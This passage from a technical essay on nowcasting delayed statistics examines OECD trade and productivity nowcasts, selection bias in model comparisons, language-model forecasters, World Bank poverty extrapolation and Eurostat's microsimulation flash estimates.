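| The same everywhere, with larger shared shocks | 1 | 0.6 | 41 |

The oil price has only 25 yearly values however many countries are in the panel. Even 79 observations are a great improvement on 25, but they are too few for a model with hundreds of coefficients.

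Researchers who want to explain the past often add a separate constant for each year, which absorbs shocks the countries share. A nowcaster can't rely on this, because the constant for a missing year is unknown.

Shared shocks also make regional averages less certain. If each country's nowcast is typically off by one point and the errors are independent, the average of 41 countries is off by about 0.16 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is off by about 0.56 points.

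### The OECD's nowcasts of trade in value added

Figures on trade in value added (TiVA) come out two to three years late. In *Nowcasting TiVA indicators* (Knutsson, Mourougane and colleagues, 2023), OECD statisticians used annual data for 1995–2020 to estimate the indicators for 2021 and 2022, both for 41 economies as a whole and for 24 sectors within each. Earlier linear nowcasts had been unstable because there were so few observations, so the statisticians pooled the countries' data and gave each country a fixed effect.

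They nowcast five indicators. Two are the domestic and foreign shares of the value added in a country's exports, which add up to 100 per cent, so one model covers both. Two more measure the domestic and foreign services contained in exports. The last is the share of a country's value added that ends up in foreign consumption and investment.

The inputs included GDP, trade, prices, employment, interest rates and commodity prices. When a country was missing more than ten values in a series, Knutsson and colleagues used the average of the other countries, which may make that country look more typical than it is. Exports, value added and output were important inputs but were also published late, so the researchers extended these series to 2022 with the same kinds of model. They call these extensions "bridges", a different sense of the word from the one in bridge regression.

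They compared five models with a first-order autoregression, which predicts each year's change from the previous year's:

- **Least squares**, using growth in value added
- **Ridge**
- **Lasso**
- **Gradient boosted trees**
- **The average** of ridge, lasso and boosted trees

A regression tree divides past observations into groups and predicts the average outcome of each group. One tree in the study starts with 301 observations and splits them by the change in GDP, then by exports and then by the interest rate. For one of the resulting groups, it predicts growth of 3 per cent. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left:

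new prediction = old prediction + *η* × (tree fitted to the remaining errors)

A small *η*, such as 0.1, keeps any single tree from having too much influence. Trees relax the assumption of a common slope, for example by letting oil prices affect the prediction only in countries with large energy imports. Their weakness is that the prediction stays flat once an input goes beyond its range in the training data, so a record rise in energy prices has the same predicted effect as the largest earlier rise.

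For each country, sector and indicator, Knutsson and colleagues kept the model with the lowest RMSE in tests on past years. These are the results for predictions one year ahead, averaged across countries:

| Indicator | Relative RMSE, whole economy | Relative RMSE, all cases | Some model beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic value added in exports | 0.69 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Domestic services in exports | 0.74 | 0.88 | 76% |
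| Foreign services in exports | 0.78 | 0.87 | 82% |
| Domestic value added in foreign demand | 0.70 | 0.89 | 67% |

Across all indicators, at least one model beat the benchmark in 76 per cent of cases. The paper's text gives gains of 32 to 40 per cent for whole economies, but the figures in its table imply 22 to 31 per cent.

The average RMSE over all cases was 1.5 percentage points. It was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower for the United States, Japan, Germany and China. Ireland had the largest errors. The domestic share of value added in its information services exports fell from almost 80 per cent in 1995 to 30 per cent in 2020, largely because of multinational companies. A pattern learned from 40 other countries is of little help in predicting such a fall.

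### How much of the lead is luck

The 76 per cent is no evidence that the models are better than the benchmark, because Knutsson and colleagues chose the best of five models using the same errors that they report. If all six methods were equally good and equally similar to one another, each would come first in one case out of six, so the benchmark would lose 83 per cent of the time. The five models resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but chance could still easily produce 76 per cent.

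Relative RMSEs are more informative because they show the size of the lead, but the same selection lowers them too. They can't exceed one, because the benchmark counts as the best model when nothing beats it. If six equally accurate methods each had 15 test years, and the errors of any two had a correlation between 0.7 and 0.9, the best of the six would, by a rough calculation, have an average relative RMSE of 0.86 to 0.91. The averages over all cases are only slightly lower, at 0.83 to 0.89.

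The results for whole economies are clearly better than chance. Their relative RMSEs of 0.69 to 0.78 are well below this range, and those for domestic value added in exports were as low as 0.44 for the United States and 0.45 for China. Boosted trees also performed best for 53 per cent of whole economies, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. But for manufacturing in the foreign demand indicator, the benchmark autoregression performed best in 46 per cent of countries, so an agency could simply use it there.

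Knutsson and colleagues also ran Diebold-Mariano tests, which compare two models' squared errors period by period and check whether the average difference could be due to chance. These tests add less than they seem to because they do not adjust for the selection. If five useless models each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 23 per cent.

The reported test results also contradict each other. For domestic value added in exports, the best model is reported to be significantly better than the benchmark in 82 per cent of cases, but the share of cases in which any model beat the benchmark is only 79 per cent. For the foreign demand indicator, the figures are 74 and 67 per cent. Some individual results also look too strong, such as a relative RMSE of 0.97 for Portuguese textiles that has three stars, which normally means significance at the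 1 per cent level. The study combined several overlapping ways of splitting the years, so the tests may have counted the same years more than once.

A fairer procedure would choose the model for each year using only errors from earlier years, and then record its error in that year. Using boosted trees for every country would also remove most of the selection, if the forecaster chose to do so before seeing the test results.

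### Trade nowcasts against later figures

The first exercise estimated the average closely. According to its country tables, the unweighted average domestic share of value added in exports would fall from 73.3 per cent in 2020 to 70.7 per cent in 2022. The OECD's *Global value chain repositioning* (2026) puts the 2022 share at about 71.1 per cent.

| Estimate for 2022 | Average of 41 economies | Error, percentage points |
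|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward from 2020 | 73.3 | +2.2 |
| Carry-forward plus average past change | 72.9 | +1.8 |
| OECD nowcast | 70.7 | −0.4 |

The second row uses an average change of −0.2 points a year, which Knutsson and colleagues calculated over all countries and sectors. Revisions to older data may account for some of the differences. Knutsson and colleagues suggest that the share fell because higher commodity prices raised the value of imported inputs. That shock affected almost every country, so this is closer to one successful prediction than to 41 separate ones.

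Results for individual countries were mixed. The 2026 brief gives approximate foreign shares for several countries in 2024 and sorts countries by how much their domestic share has changed since 2022. Together, these imply limits for 2022:

| Country | Domestic share in 2020 | Nowcast for 2022 | Range given | Implied later figure for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 77.5 | 74.3 | 73.8–74.8 | At most about 75.5 |
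| Luxembourg | 35.1 | 34.0 | 32.8–35.1 | About 32.5–35 |
| United States | 91.8 | 90.5 | 90.0–91.0 | At least about 92 |
| Ireland | 56.9 | 52.3 | 50.1–54.5 | At least about 58 |

The nowcasts for Germany and Luxembourg are consistent with the later data. For the United States and Ireland, the carry-forward estimate would have been closer, and the later figures are outside the published ranges. Those ranges were too narrow. They extend only one RMSE in each direction, which would cover about two thirds of outcomes in a single year. They are also no wider for 2022 than for 2021, although the 2022 level contains two years of errors. If those errors are independent, the 2022 range should be about 45 per cent wider.

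The brief compares nowcasts for 2022 from a later exercise, in 2024, with the official data. It describes the errors in words and in a chart, but gives no table of values or comparison with a benchmark. The mean absolute error was "relatively modest". Errors were larger for manufacturing than for whole economies, and larger for small, specialised economies. Denmark had particularly large errors, probably because of shifts in shipping, pharmaceuticals and energy.

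The brief also reports that the world average error was close to zero, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The chart averages errors with their signs, so a three-point overestimate in one country cancels a three-point underestimate in another. The near-zero average also excludes the quarter of countries with the most extreme errors. If it covers all five indicators, the errors in two of them cancel automatically, because overestimating the domestic share means underestimating the foreign share by the same amount. An average of absolute errors, alongside the same figure for the carry-forward estimate, would have been much more useful.

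For 2023 and 2024, the brief finds little sign that countries are replacing foreign inputs with domestic ones. The unweighted domestic share rises from 71.1 per cent in 2022 to 72.1 per cent in 2024. In the 2023 exercise, the typical error for one country was about 0.9 points a year. With a correlation of 0.3 between countries' errors, the average of 41 countries would typically be off by about 0.7 points after two years. The nowcasts are therefore compatible with both no change and a rise of two points.

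### Productivity nowcasts and the outcomes for 2024

Official figures for labour productivity, or output per hour worked, come out one to two years late. In *Towards more timely measures of labour productivity growth*, Dorville and colleagues (2025) built a panel of 40 countries to estimate them sooner. They combined six methods, including boosted trees and factor models, with three ways of weighting monthly and quarterly inputs, and compared the resulting 18 models with a benchmark autoregression.

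The average RMSE was about 35 per cent lower than the benchmark's. According to an OECD summary, boosted trees were best in 35 of the 40 countries, and no model beat the benchmark in Colombia. The tests covered 2015 to 2022, or eight years per country.

Selection matters even more here, because picking the best of 19 methods leaves more room for luck than picking the best of six. Under the same assumptions as before, luck alone would produce an average gain of roughly 18 to 27 per cent. It would also put the benchmark first in only about two countries out of 40, so the benchmark's single win is very weak evidence. The record of boosted trees is much stronger evidence, since luck would make them best in about seven countries.

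The evidence for estimating the weights on monthly inputs, rather than setting them in advance, is weaker. Models with estimated weights did better in 30 of the 40 countries. But if this compares the better of two models with estimated weights against a single model with fixed weights, chance alone would produce about 27.

The OECD's *Compendium of Productivity Indicators 2025* used these models to nowcast productivity growth for 2024. A year later, the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) gave the outcomes, in per cent:

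| Country | Nowcast for 2024 | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Korea | Modest gain | 1.8 |
| Germany | Decline | −0.4 |
| Italy | Decline | −1.4 |
| Japan | Slight decline | −1.3 |
| Poland | Close to zero | 5.1 |
| Denmark | Decline | 3.0 |
| Mexico | Decline | 2.0 |
| Croatia | Above 2.5 | −1.3 |

The nowcast got the direction right for five of these nine countries and wrong for three. It missed Poland by about five points and Croatia by at least 3.8, though the compendium had warned that the figure for Croatia was very uncertain. The later report tends to name countries with unusual results, so the table probably makes the nowcasts look worse than they were overall. It still shows that a large average gain in past tests does not make a nowcast reliable for a particular country.

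The nowcast average for the OECD was 0.4 per cent and the published average was 1.2 per cent, but the two averages are not comparable. The nowcast average gives every country the same weight, while the published one weights countries by hours worked, so the United States counts for much more.

The compendium's error range for the average is too narrow. The compendium divides the typical country's error by the square root of 40, which is correct only if errors are independent between countries. If the correlation between countries' errors is 0.3, the range should be about 3.6 times as wide.

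For 2025, the OECD uses nowcasts only for countries without usable annual or quarterly accounts. It puts growth at about 1.3 per cent in Japan and 1.8 per cent in Korea. Quarterly data gave 1.7 per cent for the United States, close to the OECD's nowcast.

### Pretrained models

A panel uses data on the same statistic from other countries. A pretrained time-series model, such as Amazon's Chronos or Google's TimesFM, uses a much wider range of data, because it is trained to predict a large collection of series from many fields. A forecaster can give it twenty annual values and get a forecast without estimating any coefficients.

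Such a model could beat an autoregression fitted to those twenty values, because it was trained on many more examples of how long trends last and how quickly jumps fade. But if its only input is the target's own past, it is still extrapolating, so it is best used as a tougher benchmark. For a nowcast, the forecaster needs a version that also accepts explanatory series.

Language models learn from text and can search the web for new releases. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on releases of 16 US indicators, including GDP, inflation and unemployment, from December 2025 to early May 2026. The models searched the web and produced a new estimate every hour until the official release.

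Their main score compares each model with the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It weights each indicator by how strongly share prices have reacted to surprises in it:

score = (*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*)

The nowcasts and the economists' forecast each imply a movement in share prices after the release. *M* is the sum of squared errors in the model's implied movements, and *C* is the same sum for the economists' forecast. A score of zero means that the two were equally accurate, and a positive score means that the model did better.

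GPT-5 scored +0.004, practically a tie with the economists. The other three models did worse, though two of them still beat an automatic ARIMA model. The models did relatively well on production and housing and badly on consumer prices and retail sales. All four date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried a team of agents in which one did research and another checked the result. The team scored +0.020, against −0.080 for a single agent using the same model. It stayed closer to the economists' forecast, with predicted surprises averaging 0.26 on a standard scale, compared with 0.97 for the single agent and 0.62 for the actual surprises. As with shrinkage in a regression, making smaller departures from a good starting point reduced the error when a departure was wrong. The team also got the direction right more often, in 54 per cent of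 releases against 38 per cent.

These results don't transfer directly to late annual statistics, because the US indicators come out within weeks or months and professional forecasts exist for all of them. For trade in value added or emissions per unit of GDP, a language model would probably be most useful for finding provisional national figures and early estimates, which a simpler model could then use as inputs.

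### Why past years are a poor test

Suppose someone asks a language model in 2026 to estimate world emissions per unit of GDP for 2020, using only information from October 2021. The official figure has since appeared in databases, reports and news articles that may be in the model's training data, so an accurate answer could be recalled rather than estimated. Telling the model to ignore later information does not guarantee that it will. Even if the model cannot reproduce the figure, its estimate may reflect training data on how quickly economies recovered from the pandemic, which nobody knew in October 2021.

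Web search gives models a second way to get the answer. When Zhao and colleagues let the models keep estimating for five days after a release, the estimates moved to the published value. Pretrained time-series models have a similar problem if their training data included the target or closely related series.

A fair test therefore needs figures that came out after the model's training ended and after the forecaster saved the estimate. For monthly US data, that takes weeks. For a late annual statistic, it takes years. Suppose the lag is 30 months, and an agency saves an estimate for the current year every December, starting in 2026:

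| Estimate saved in December | Official figure available |
|---|---|
| 2026 | End of June 2029 |
| 2027 | End of June 2030 |
| 2028 | End of June 2031 |
| 2029 | End of June 2032 |

The agency would wait five and a half years for four results, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

The long lag lets a forecaster test a model without waiting for new figures. With a 30-month lag, the figure for 2023 came out at the end of June 2026. If a model's training ended in December 2025, its training data cannot include that figure, although it may include much other data about 2023. The model's estimate for 2023 is therefore a fair test if the forecaster turns off web search. An older open model, whose training ended in December 2023, allows three such tests, for 2021, 2022 and 2023. But all three estimates use information up to the same date, so one missed shock could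 make all three wrong.

Testing many countries at once provides less evidence than the number of countries would imply. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 between countries, one year's results for 41 countries provide only about as much information as three independent results.

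## Nowcasting poverty and income inequality from old household surveys

Many countries have too few poverty surveys to nowcast poverty with a regression on past poverty rates. *Nowcasting Global Poverty* (Castaneda Aguilar, Mahler and Newhouse, 2019) reports that in October 2019 the latest survey in the average developing country dated from 2013. Nineteen economies with more than a million people had no international poverty estimate, and 12 had only one.

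One household survey contains much more information than one annual value of most other statistics, because it records the income or consumption of thousands of households. A forecaster can update these records and count the poor again. The World Bank updates the records by applying the same growth rate to everyone in a country. Eurostat instead changes the jobs, pay, taxes and benefits of individual people in the survey.

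### Scaling the last distribution

The World Bank's method has four steps:

1. Take the distribution of consumption or income per person from the last survey.
2. Find the growth in real GDP per person since then.
3. Raise everyone's consumption by a fixed fraction of that growth.
4. Count the share of people who are still below the poverty line.

In symbols, with *w* for a person's consumption in the survey, *g* for growth and *z* for the poverty line,

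poverty rate = share of people with *w* × (1 + *βg*) < *z*

Researchers estimate the pass-through rate, *β*, by regressing growth in average survey consumption on growth in the national accounts. *Constructing Comparable Global Poverty Trends* (Mahler, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the Bank's current values as 0.7 for consumption surveys and 1 for income surveys. For consumption surveys, people probably save the other 30 per cent of growth.

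Suppose a survey covers ten people, the poverty line is $3 a day, and real GDP per person has grown by 20 per cent since the survey. With a pass-through rate of 0.7, everyone's consumption rises by 14 per cent:

| Person | Survey | With 70% pass-through | With full pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | $2.05 | $2.16 |
| 2 | $2.20 | $2.51 | $2.64 |
| 3 | $2.55 | $2.91 | $3.06 |
| 4 | $2.70 | $3.08 | $3.24 |
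| 5 | $2.90 | $3.31 | $3.48 |
| 6–10 | Above $3 | Above $3 | Above $3 |
| Poverty rate | 50% | 30% | 20% |

How much growth changes the poverty rate depends on how many people are just below the line. In a 2009–10 survey of Nigeria, 53.3 per cent of people were below the Bank's line at the time, $1.90 a day. Applying the full 13 per cent growth in GDP per person up to 2015 gave a nowcast of 47.0 per cent, a fall of about half a percentage point for each per cent of growth. With a pass-through rate of 0.7, the nowcast would have been about 49 per cent. In a country where hardly anyone is near the line, even a large error in growth makes little difference to the nowcast.

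The pass-through rate matters more as a survey gets older. If GDP per person grows by 3 per cent a year for ten years, consumption rises by 34 per cent with full pass-through, compared with 24 per cent at a rate of 0.7. In a country like Nigeria, that gap could change the estimated poverty rate by around five percentage points.

### A test on held-out surveys

Mahler, Castañeda Aguilar and Newhouse (2022), in *Nowcasting Global Poverty*, tested the scaling method by hiding known poverty rates and trying to predict them. They compared it with statistical learning models that used more than 1,000 variables from the World Bank's development database and from satellite data. Scaling by a fraction of GDP growth did nearly as well as the best of these models. It also did better than every model that predicted the poverty rate directly, even when the last survey was up to five years old.

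The 2019 draft of the same study describes such a test in detail. The researchers divided each country's history into intervals between surveys and held back the last one. Mali had surveys in 1994, 2001, 2006 and 2010, so they trained the models on the first two intervals and then predicted poverty in 2010 from the 2006 survey. They gave each country the same total weight in training, however many surveys it had.

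The table shows the average absolute errors reported in the draft, in percentage points. The random forest, which averages many regression trees, was the best of five learning methods. The last two rows are hypothetical because they use information from the hidden survey.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random forest predicts the poverty rate directly | 5.34 |
| Scale by all of the growth in the national accounts | 2.82 |
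| Scale by a fraction of that growth | 2.73 |
| Scale by the growth a random forest predicts | 2.66 |
| Scale by the true growth in the survey average | 1.80 |
| Use the true growth and the true change in inequality | 0.83 |

The random forest beat simple scaling by only 0.07 points, and even that may be partly luck, because Castaneda Aguilar and colleagues identified the best learning method from its errors on the test data. Employment growth was the most useful variable, followed by two measures of growth in the national accounts, and little else mattered much.

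Models that predicted the poverty rate directly did badly partly because they ignored the country's last survey. If a country is poorer than its health, education and trade figures suggest, such a model can predict a rise in poverty when nothing has got worse. A model that predicted the change in the poverty rate would have been a fairer comparison. The draft doesn't include an estimate that carries the last known rate forward unchanged, so it doesn't show how much adjusting for growth improved on that rate.

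The full-growth method had a median error of only 0.56 points, but its errors exceeded 15 points in six countries. The expected error increased with the age of the survey, from about half a point for surveys less than two years old to eight points for those ten years old. With gaps of more than four years, the method tended to predict too little poverty, as one would expect if it passes on too much growth.

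The hypothetical rows show that perfect knowledge of average growth would cut the error by 36 per cent. Knowing both average growth and the change in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, would cut it by 71 per cent. For the last row, the researchers assumed that growth rates rise or fall steadily from the poorest people to the richest. Changes in inequality are hard to predict, so the Bank still assumes there are none.

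Some apparent errors come from the surveys. When the researchers tested only pairs of surveys with comparable methods, the error of the full-growth method fell from 2.82 to 2.24 points. Viet Nam is an extreme case. Its surveys put extreme poverty at 17.6 per cent in 2008 and 5.2 per cent in 2010, but the 2010 survey had begun to count the value of living in one's own home and of durable goods. In the 2025 note, Mahler and colleagues work backwards from the 2010 survey using economic growth and get 6.4 per cent for 2008. A nowcast for 2010 based on the 2008 survey would have looked far too high even with the right growth rate. The first step in checking a poverty nowcast is therefore to find out whether the questionnaire changed.

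### The pandemic years

During the pandemic, the Bank used the method under much worse conditions. In April 2020, it extrapolated each country's last survey using projections of GDP growth, and it later published seven updates. From October 2022, it also used phone surveys and microsimulations where it could.

The World Bank's *Off target?* compares predicted changes in poverty with the changes measured in later surveys, for 54 countries in 2020 and 50 in 2021. The nowcasts were fairly close in most countries but far off in some. The global error was relatively small, partly because errors in different countries offset each other.

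That is encouraging, but the later world figures still rely partly on extrapolation, so the comparison partly checks the method against itself. The countries with surveys were also not typical. Of the 62 countries in Europe and Latin America, 34 had a survey estimate for 2020, compared with six of the 70 in the Middle East and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Extreme poverty in 2020 was about 0.5 per cent in Europe and Central Asia and 38 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the check covered many countries where a large error was almost impossible and few where one was likely.

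In Brazil, the nowcast got the direction of change in poverty wrong in both 2020 and 2021. GDP fell sharply in 2020, so the Bank predicted more poverty, but the government paid large cash transfers to 67 million people and poverty fell. In 2021, the economy recovered and the Bank predicted less poverty, but most of the transfers had stopped and poverty rose. *September 2024 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)*, by Aron, Castaneda Aguilar and colleagues (2024), shows the same pattern for Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole, with extreme poverty at 4.2 per cent in 2019, 3.8 per cent in 2020 and 4.5 per cent in 2021.

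In Kenya, the Bank expected the strong recovery of 2021 to reduce poverty, but the surveys showed that extreme poverty rose by about one percentage point, so the estimate was off by more than one point. Growth came mainly from services, which do little for the mostly rural poor. Measurement problems also contributed to the error. The consumption data left out housing costs and price differences within Kenya, and the national and international poverty lines used different prices to adjust for inflation.

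A model of government transfers could have corrected much of the error in Brazil but would not have helped in Kenya, where a forecaster would have needed better price data and separate growth rates for farming and services.

### How the World Bank nowcasts now

Until 2024, the Bank's scaling rule used all of the growth in household consumption from the national accounts for most countries, and GDP growth for Sub-Saharan Africa. The new rule uses growth in real GDP per person for low- and lower-middle-income countries and in real household consumption per person for richer ones, with the pass-through rates given above. Mahler and Newhouse (2024), in *Changes to the Extrapolation Method for Global Poverty Estimation*, found that the new rule reduced the average error on held-out data by 7.5 per cent. They estimate that this is 60 per cent of the improvement possible with the available information,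 which implies that even an ideal rule would reduce the error by only about 12.5 per cent.

Since September 2024, the Bank's poverty database has included nowcasts up to the current year. Some come from a global model that applies the same rule everywhere, so that the results can be added up for regions and the world. Others come from the Bank's country specialists, whose methods vary between countries and over time. Aron and colleagues recommend the specialists' estimates to users interested in a single country.

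In its September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 10.1 per cent of the world's population, or 824 million people, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and nowcast 9.8 per cent for 2026. The poverty line is now $3 a day in 2021 prices, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. The nowcasts use the Bank's growth projections from June 2026, so part of each estimate for 2026 is a forecast.

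New surveys can change these figures as much as two years of growth can. The September update lowered the 2024 rate from 10.4 to 10.1 per cent, mainly because a new survey replaced an extrapolation in South Asia. The Bank expects the rate to fall by the same amount between 2024 and 2026. In March, the World Bank (2026) had raised the 2024 rate for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan from 11.8 to 14.4 per cent after adding a new survey for Pakistan.

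The Bank's 2024 figures contain the same kind of extrapolation as nowcasts, although the Bank does not call them that. A survey counts towards a region's minimum coverage if it took place within three years of the reference year, and the Bank scales it to that year. Surveys from before 2020 do not count for later years. Countries without any survey get their region's average rate. For a single country, the date of the last survey therefore indicates how reliable an estimate is better than whether the Bank calls it a nowcast.

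### Eurostat's microsimulation

The World Bank's method cannot nowcast the EU's main poverty measure because it assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. That measure, the at-risk-of-poverty rate, is the share of people whose disposable income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 per cent of the national median. If every income rises by 5 per cent, the median and the poverty line also rise by 5 per cent, and nobody crosses the line. The Gini coefficient doesn't change either. The method therefore always predicts no change in relative poverty or inequality.

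Eurostat uses microsimulation, which calculates the taxes and benefits of each household in a survey from the legal rules. The rules are in EUROMOD, a model that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre maintains with national teams. Eurostat's *Flash estimates of income inequalities and poverty indicators for 2025 (FE 2025)* (2026) describes the latest version of the procedure, from May 2026. In outline, it has five steps:

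1. Take the household records from the EU's 2024 income survey, which asked about incomes in 2023.
2. Change people's employment status to match the 2025 labour force survey.
3. Update earnings and any benefits that the model cannot calculate.
4. Apply the tax and benefit rules of 2025.
5. Recalculate the median, the poverty line and the share of people below it, and compare the result with the year before.

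In the second step, Eurostat chooses which people in the income survey lose or find a job. It uses the labour force survey, which interviews many people in consecutive quarters, to estimate each person's probability of losing or finding a job from their age, education, occupation, type of contract and other characteristics. It then ranks people by this probability and changes the employment status of those at the top until the number of changes matches the actual net change in employment.

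This ranking can assign too many job losses to the most vulnerable people. Suppose 100 temporary workers each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their job and 900 permanent workers each have a 1 per cent chance. The expected total is 19 job losses, ten among temporary workers and nine among permanent ones. Ranking by probability would assign all 19 to temporary workers. Eurostat reduces the problem by setting the number of job losses separately by sex, age, type of contract and sector, wherever the sample is large enough.

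The procedure also reproduces only net changes. If 50,000 people in a group lose their jobs and 50,000 others find one, total employment is unchanged and the model changes nobody's employment status, although the two sets of households may have very different incomes. The procedure selects people to make simulated employment changes match actual ones, so a close match is not evidence that the poverty estimates are accurate, though Eurostat presents it as a sign that the model works well.

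People who find work in the simulation get the monthly pay of a similar worker in the survey, multiplied by an estimated number of months worked. People who lose their jobs keep only part of their annual earnings, and EUROMOD adds unemployment benefits if they qualify. For everyone else, wages in most countries rise with labour costs in their sector, and benefits based on past contributions, such as pensions, follow the official indexation rules or average increases.

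These details can change relative poverty even if employment stays the same. Suppose the poverty line is €900 a month and a pensioner has €910. Wages and median income rise by 5 per cent, which raises the line to €945, but pensions rise by only 3 per cent. The pensioner then has €937 and counts as poor, despite having more money. In the 2025 estimates, poverty among older people tended to rise for this reason in Czechia, Finland, Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia. It fell in Denmark, Estonia and Latvia, where pensions rose faster than wages.

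Eurostat checks the results against national accounts and consults each country's statistical office before publication. It withholds national estimates that look too volatile or depend too heavily on the model's assumptions. This is sensible, but it leaves some of the hardest cases out of the published record.

### Flash estimates against survey results

Flash estimates appear about a year before the survey figures. For example, Eurostat published its estimates for 2023 incomes in June 2024, and the survey results followed in 2025. Eurostat temporarily changed its methods for 2020 and 2021, so the present approach has a short track record.

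According to Eurostat's *Flash estimates of income inequalities* (2025), the EU's poverty rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points in 2023, but the survey rate was 16.2 per cent for both 2022 and 2023 incomes. The flash estimate for 2024 was 16.1 per cent. *The Brussels Times*' *EU poverty risk rate rises to 16.3%, flash data suggest little relief* (2026) reports the survey result and the next estimate.

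| Income year | Last survey rate | Flash estimate | Survey result | Error of flash estimate | Error of carry-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 16.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2024 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 16.3 | 16.4 | Not yet available | – | – |

In both years, using the last survey rate unchanged would have been more accurate. An error of 0.2 points corresponds to about 900,000 people, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Eurostat considered neither the predicted fall of 0.2 points in 2023 nor the predicted rise of 0.1 points in 2025 statistically significant. These two years therefore don't show that reusing the last rate is the better method. They also provide no evidence that the simulation improves the estimate of the EU average in a calm year.

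Both estimates were too low, as one would expect if the model overestimates benefits. Eurostat says it may do so because it assumes that everyone entitled to a benefit claims it. But two errors would be in the same direction half the time by chance.

The simulation could be more useful for individual countries and groups, where changes are larger. For 2023, Eurostat estimated a significant fall in the poverty rate in six countries, a significant rise in four and no significant change in the other 17. It also estimated that child poverty across the EU fell by 0.8 points, four times the overall fall. Estimated inequality was almost unchanged. Incomes rose by 6.3 per cent in the bottom fifth of the population and 6.1 per cent in the top fifth, so the ratio of top to bottom incomes fell by about 0.2 per cent.

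Sampling error makes such national estimates hard to check. For a poverty rate *p* and an effective sample of *n* independent people, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a poverty rate of 16 per cent and an illustrative effective sample of 5,000, the standard error is 0.52 percentage points. If two yearly surveys interviewed entirely different people, the change between them would have a 95 per cent margin of ±1.4 points. Interviewing some of the same households again reduces this margin, to ±1.0 points if the sampling errors of the two years have a correlation of 0.5. A flash estimate that predicts a rise of 0.5 points could therefore be exactly right and look wrong when the survey comes out, or be wrong and look right. Only a comparison over many countries and years could show whether the simulation is more accurate than the carry-forward estimate, and it should include the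 estimates that Eurostat withheld.

### When policy detail is worth its cost

Adjusting the last survey for growth alone is often enough to nowcast poverty against an absolute line if the survey is recent and tax and benefit rules have hardly changed. There is also little practical alternative for global estimates, because nobody maintains comparable tax and benefit models for every country.

A forecaster can judge roughly whether a new benefit is too large to ignore by comparing it with the effect of growth on daily income at the poverty line, which is the line multiplied by the growth that reaches households. With a line of $3 and a fall of 5 per cent, the effect is 15 cents a day. The forecaster can ignore a programme that pays two cents per person per day, but one that pays 60 cents to most people near the line matters more than growth. A model using growth alone would count someone on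 $3.10 as newly poor because the recession would cut their income to about $2.95, even though the benefit would then raise it to $3.55.

In such a case, the forecaster may need to simulate only one programme. After scaling the survey records by growth, they add the payment to the incomes of households that qualify and count the poor again. If only half of those entitled usually claim, it is better to give the full payment to a random half of them than half the payment to everyone, because half a payment might lift nobody over the poverty line. The forecaster also has to remove the payment in the year the programme ends. This method addresses the error in Brazil with a small fraction of the work a full model requires.

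A full microsimulation is worth considering when many tax and benefit rules change at once, when the target is a relative poverty rate or an inequality measure, or when a government wants separate results for children and pensioners. It takes a lot of work and data. EUROMOD needs national teams to keep its rules up to date, and Eurostat also needs large labour force surveys every year. Where many people work informally, tax and benefit rules explain less of household income. A ten-year-old survey may also have an outdated mix of jobs and family sizes, which makes it harder to tell who qualifies for which benefits.

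If the last full survey is that old, it may be better to spend the money on a short new one. Statisticians can ask a few questions about housing, work or food and estimate consumption from the answers, using the relationship between the two in the last full survey. At least one question needs to cover something that changes quickly in a crisis. In simulations by the World Bank, a model without such an indicator estimated poverty at 46 per cent when the true rate was 84 per cent, and adding one removed almost all of the bias. This works only if the indicator has the same relationship with consumption during the crisis as before. Food purchases, for example, would be misleading if the government started handing out free food.
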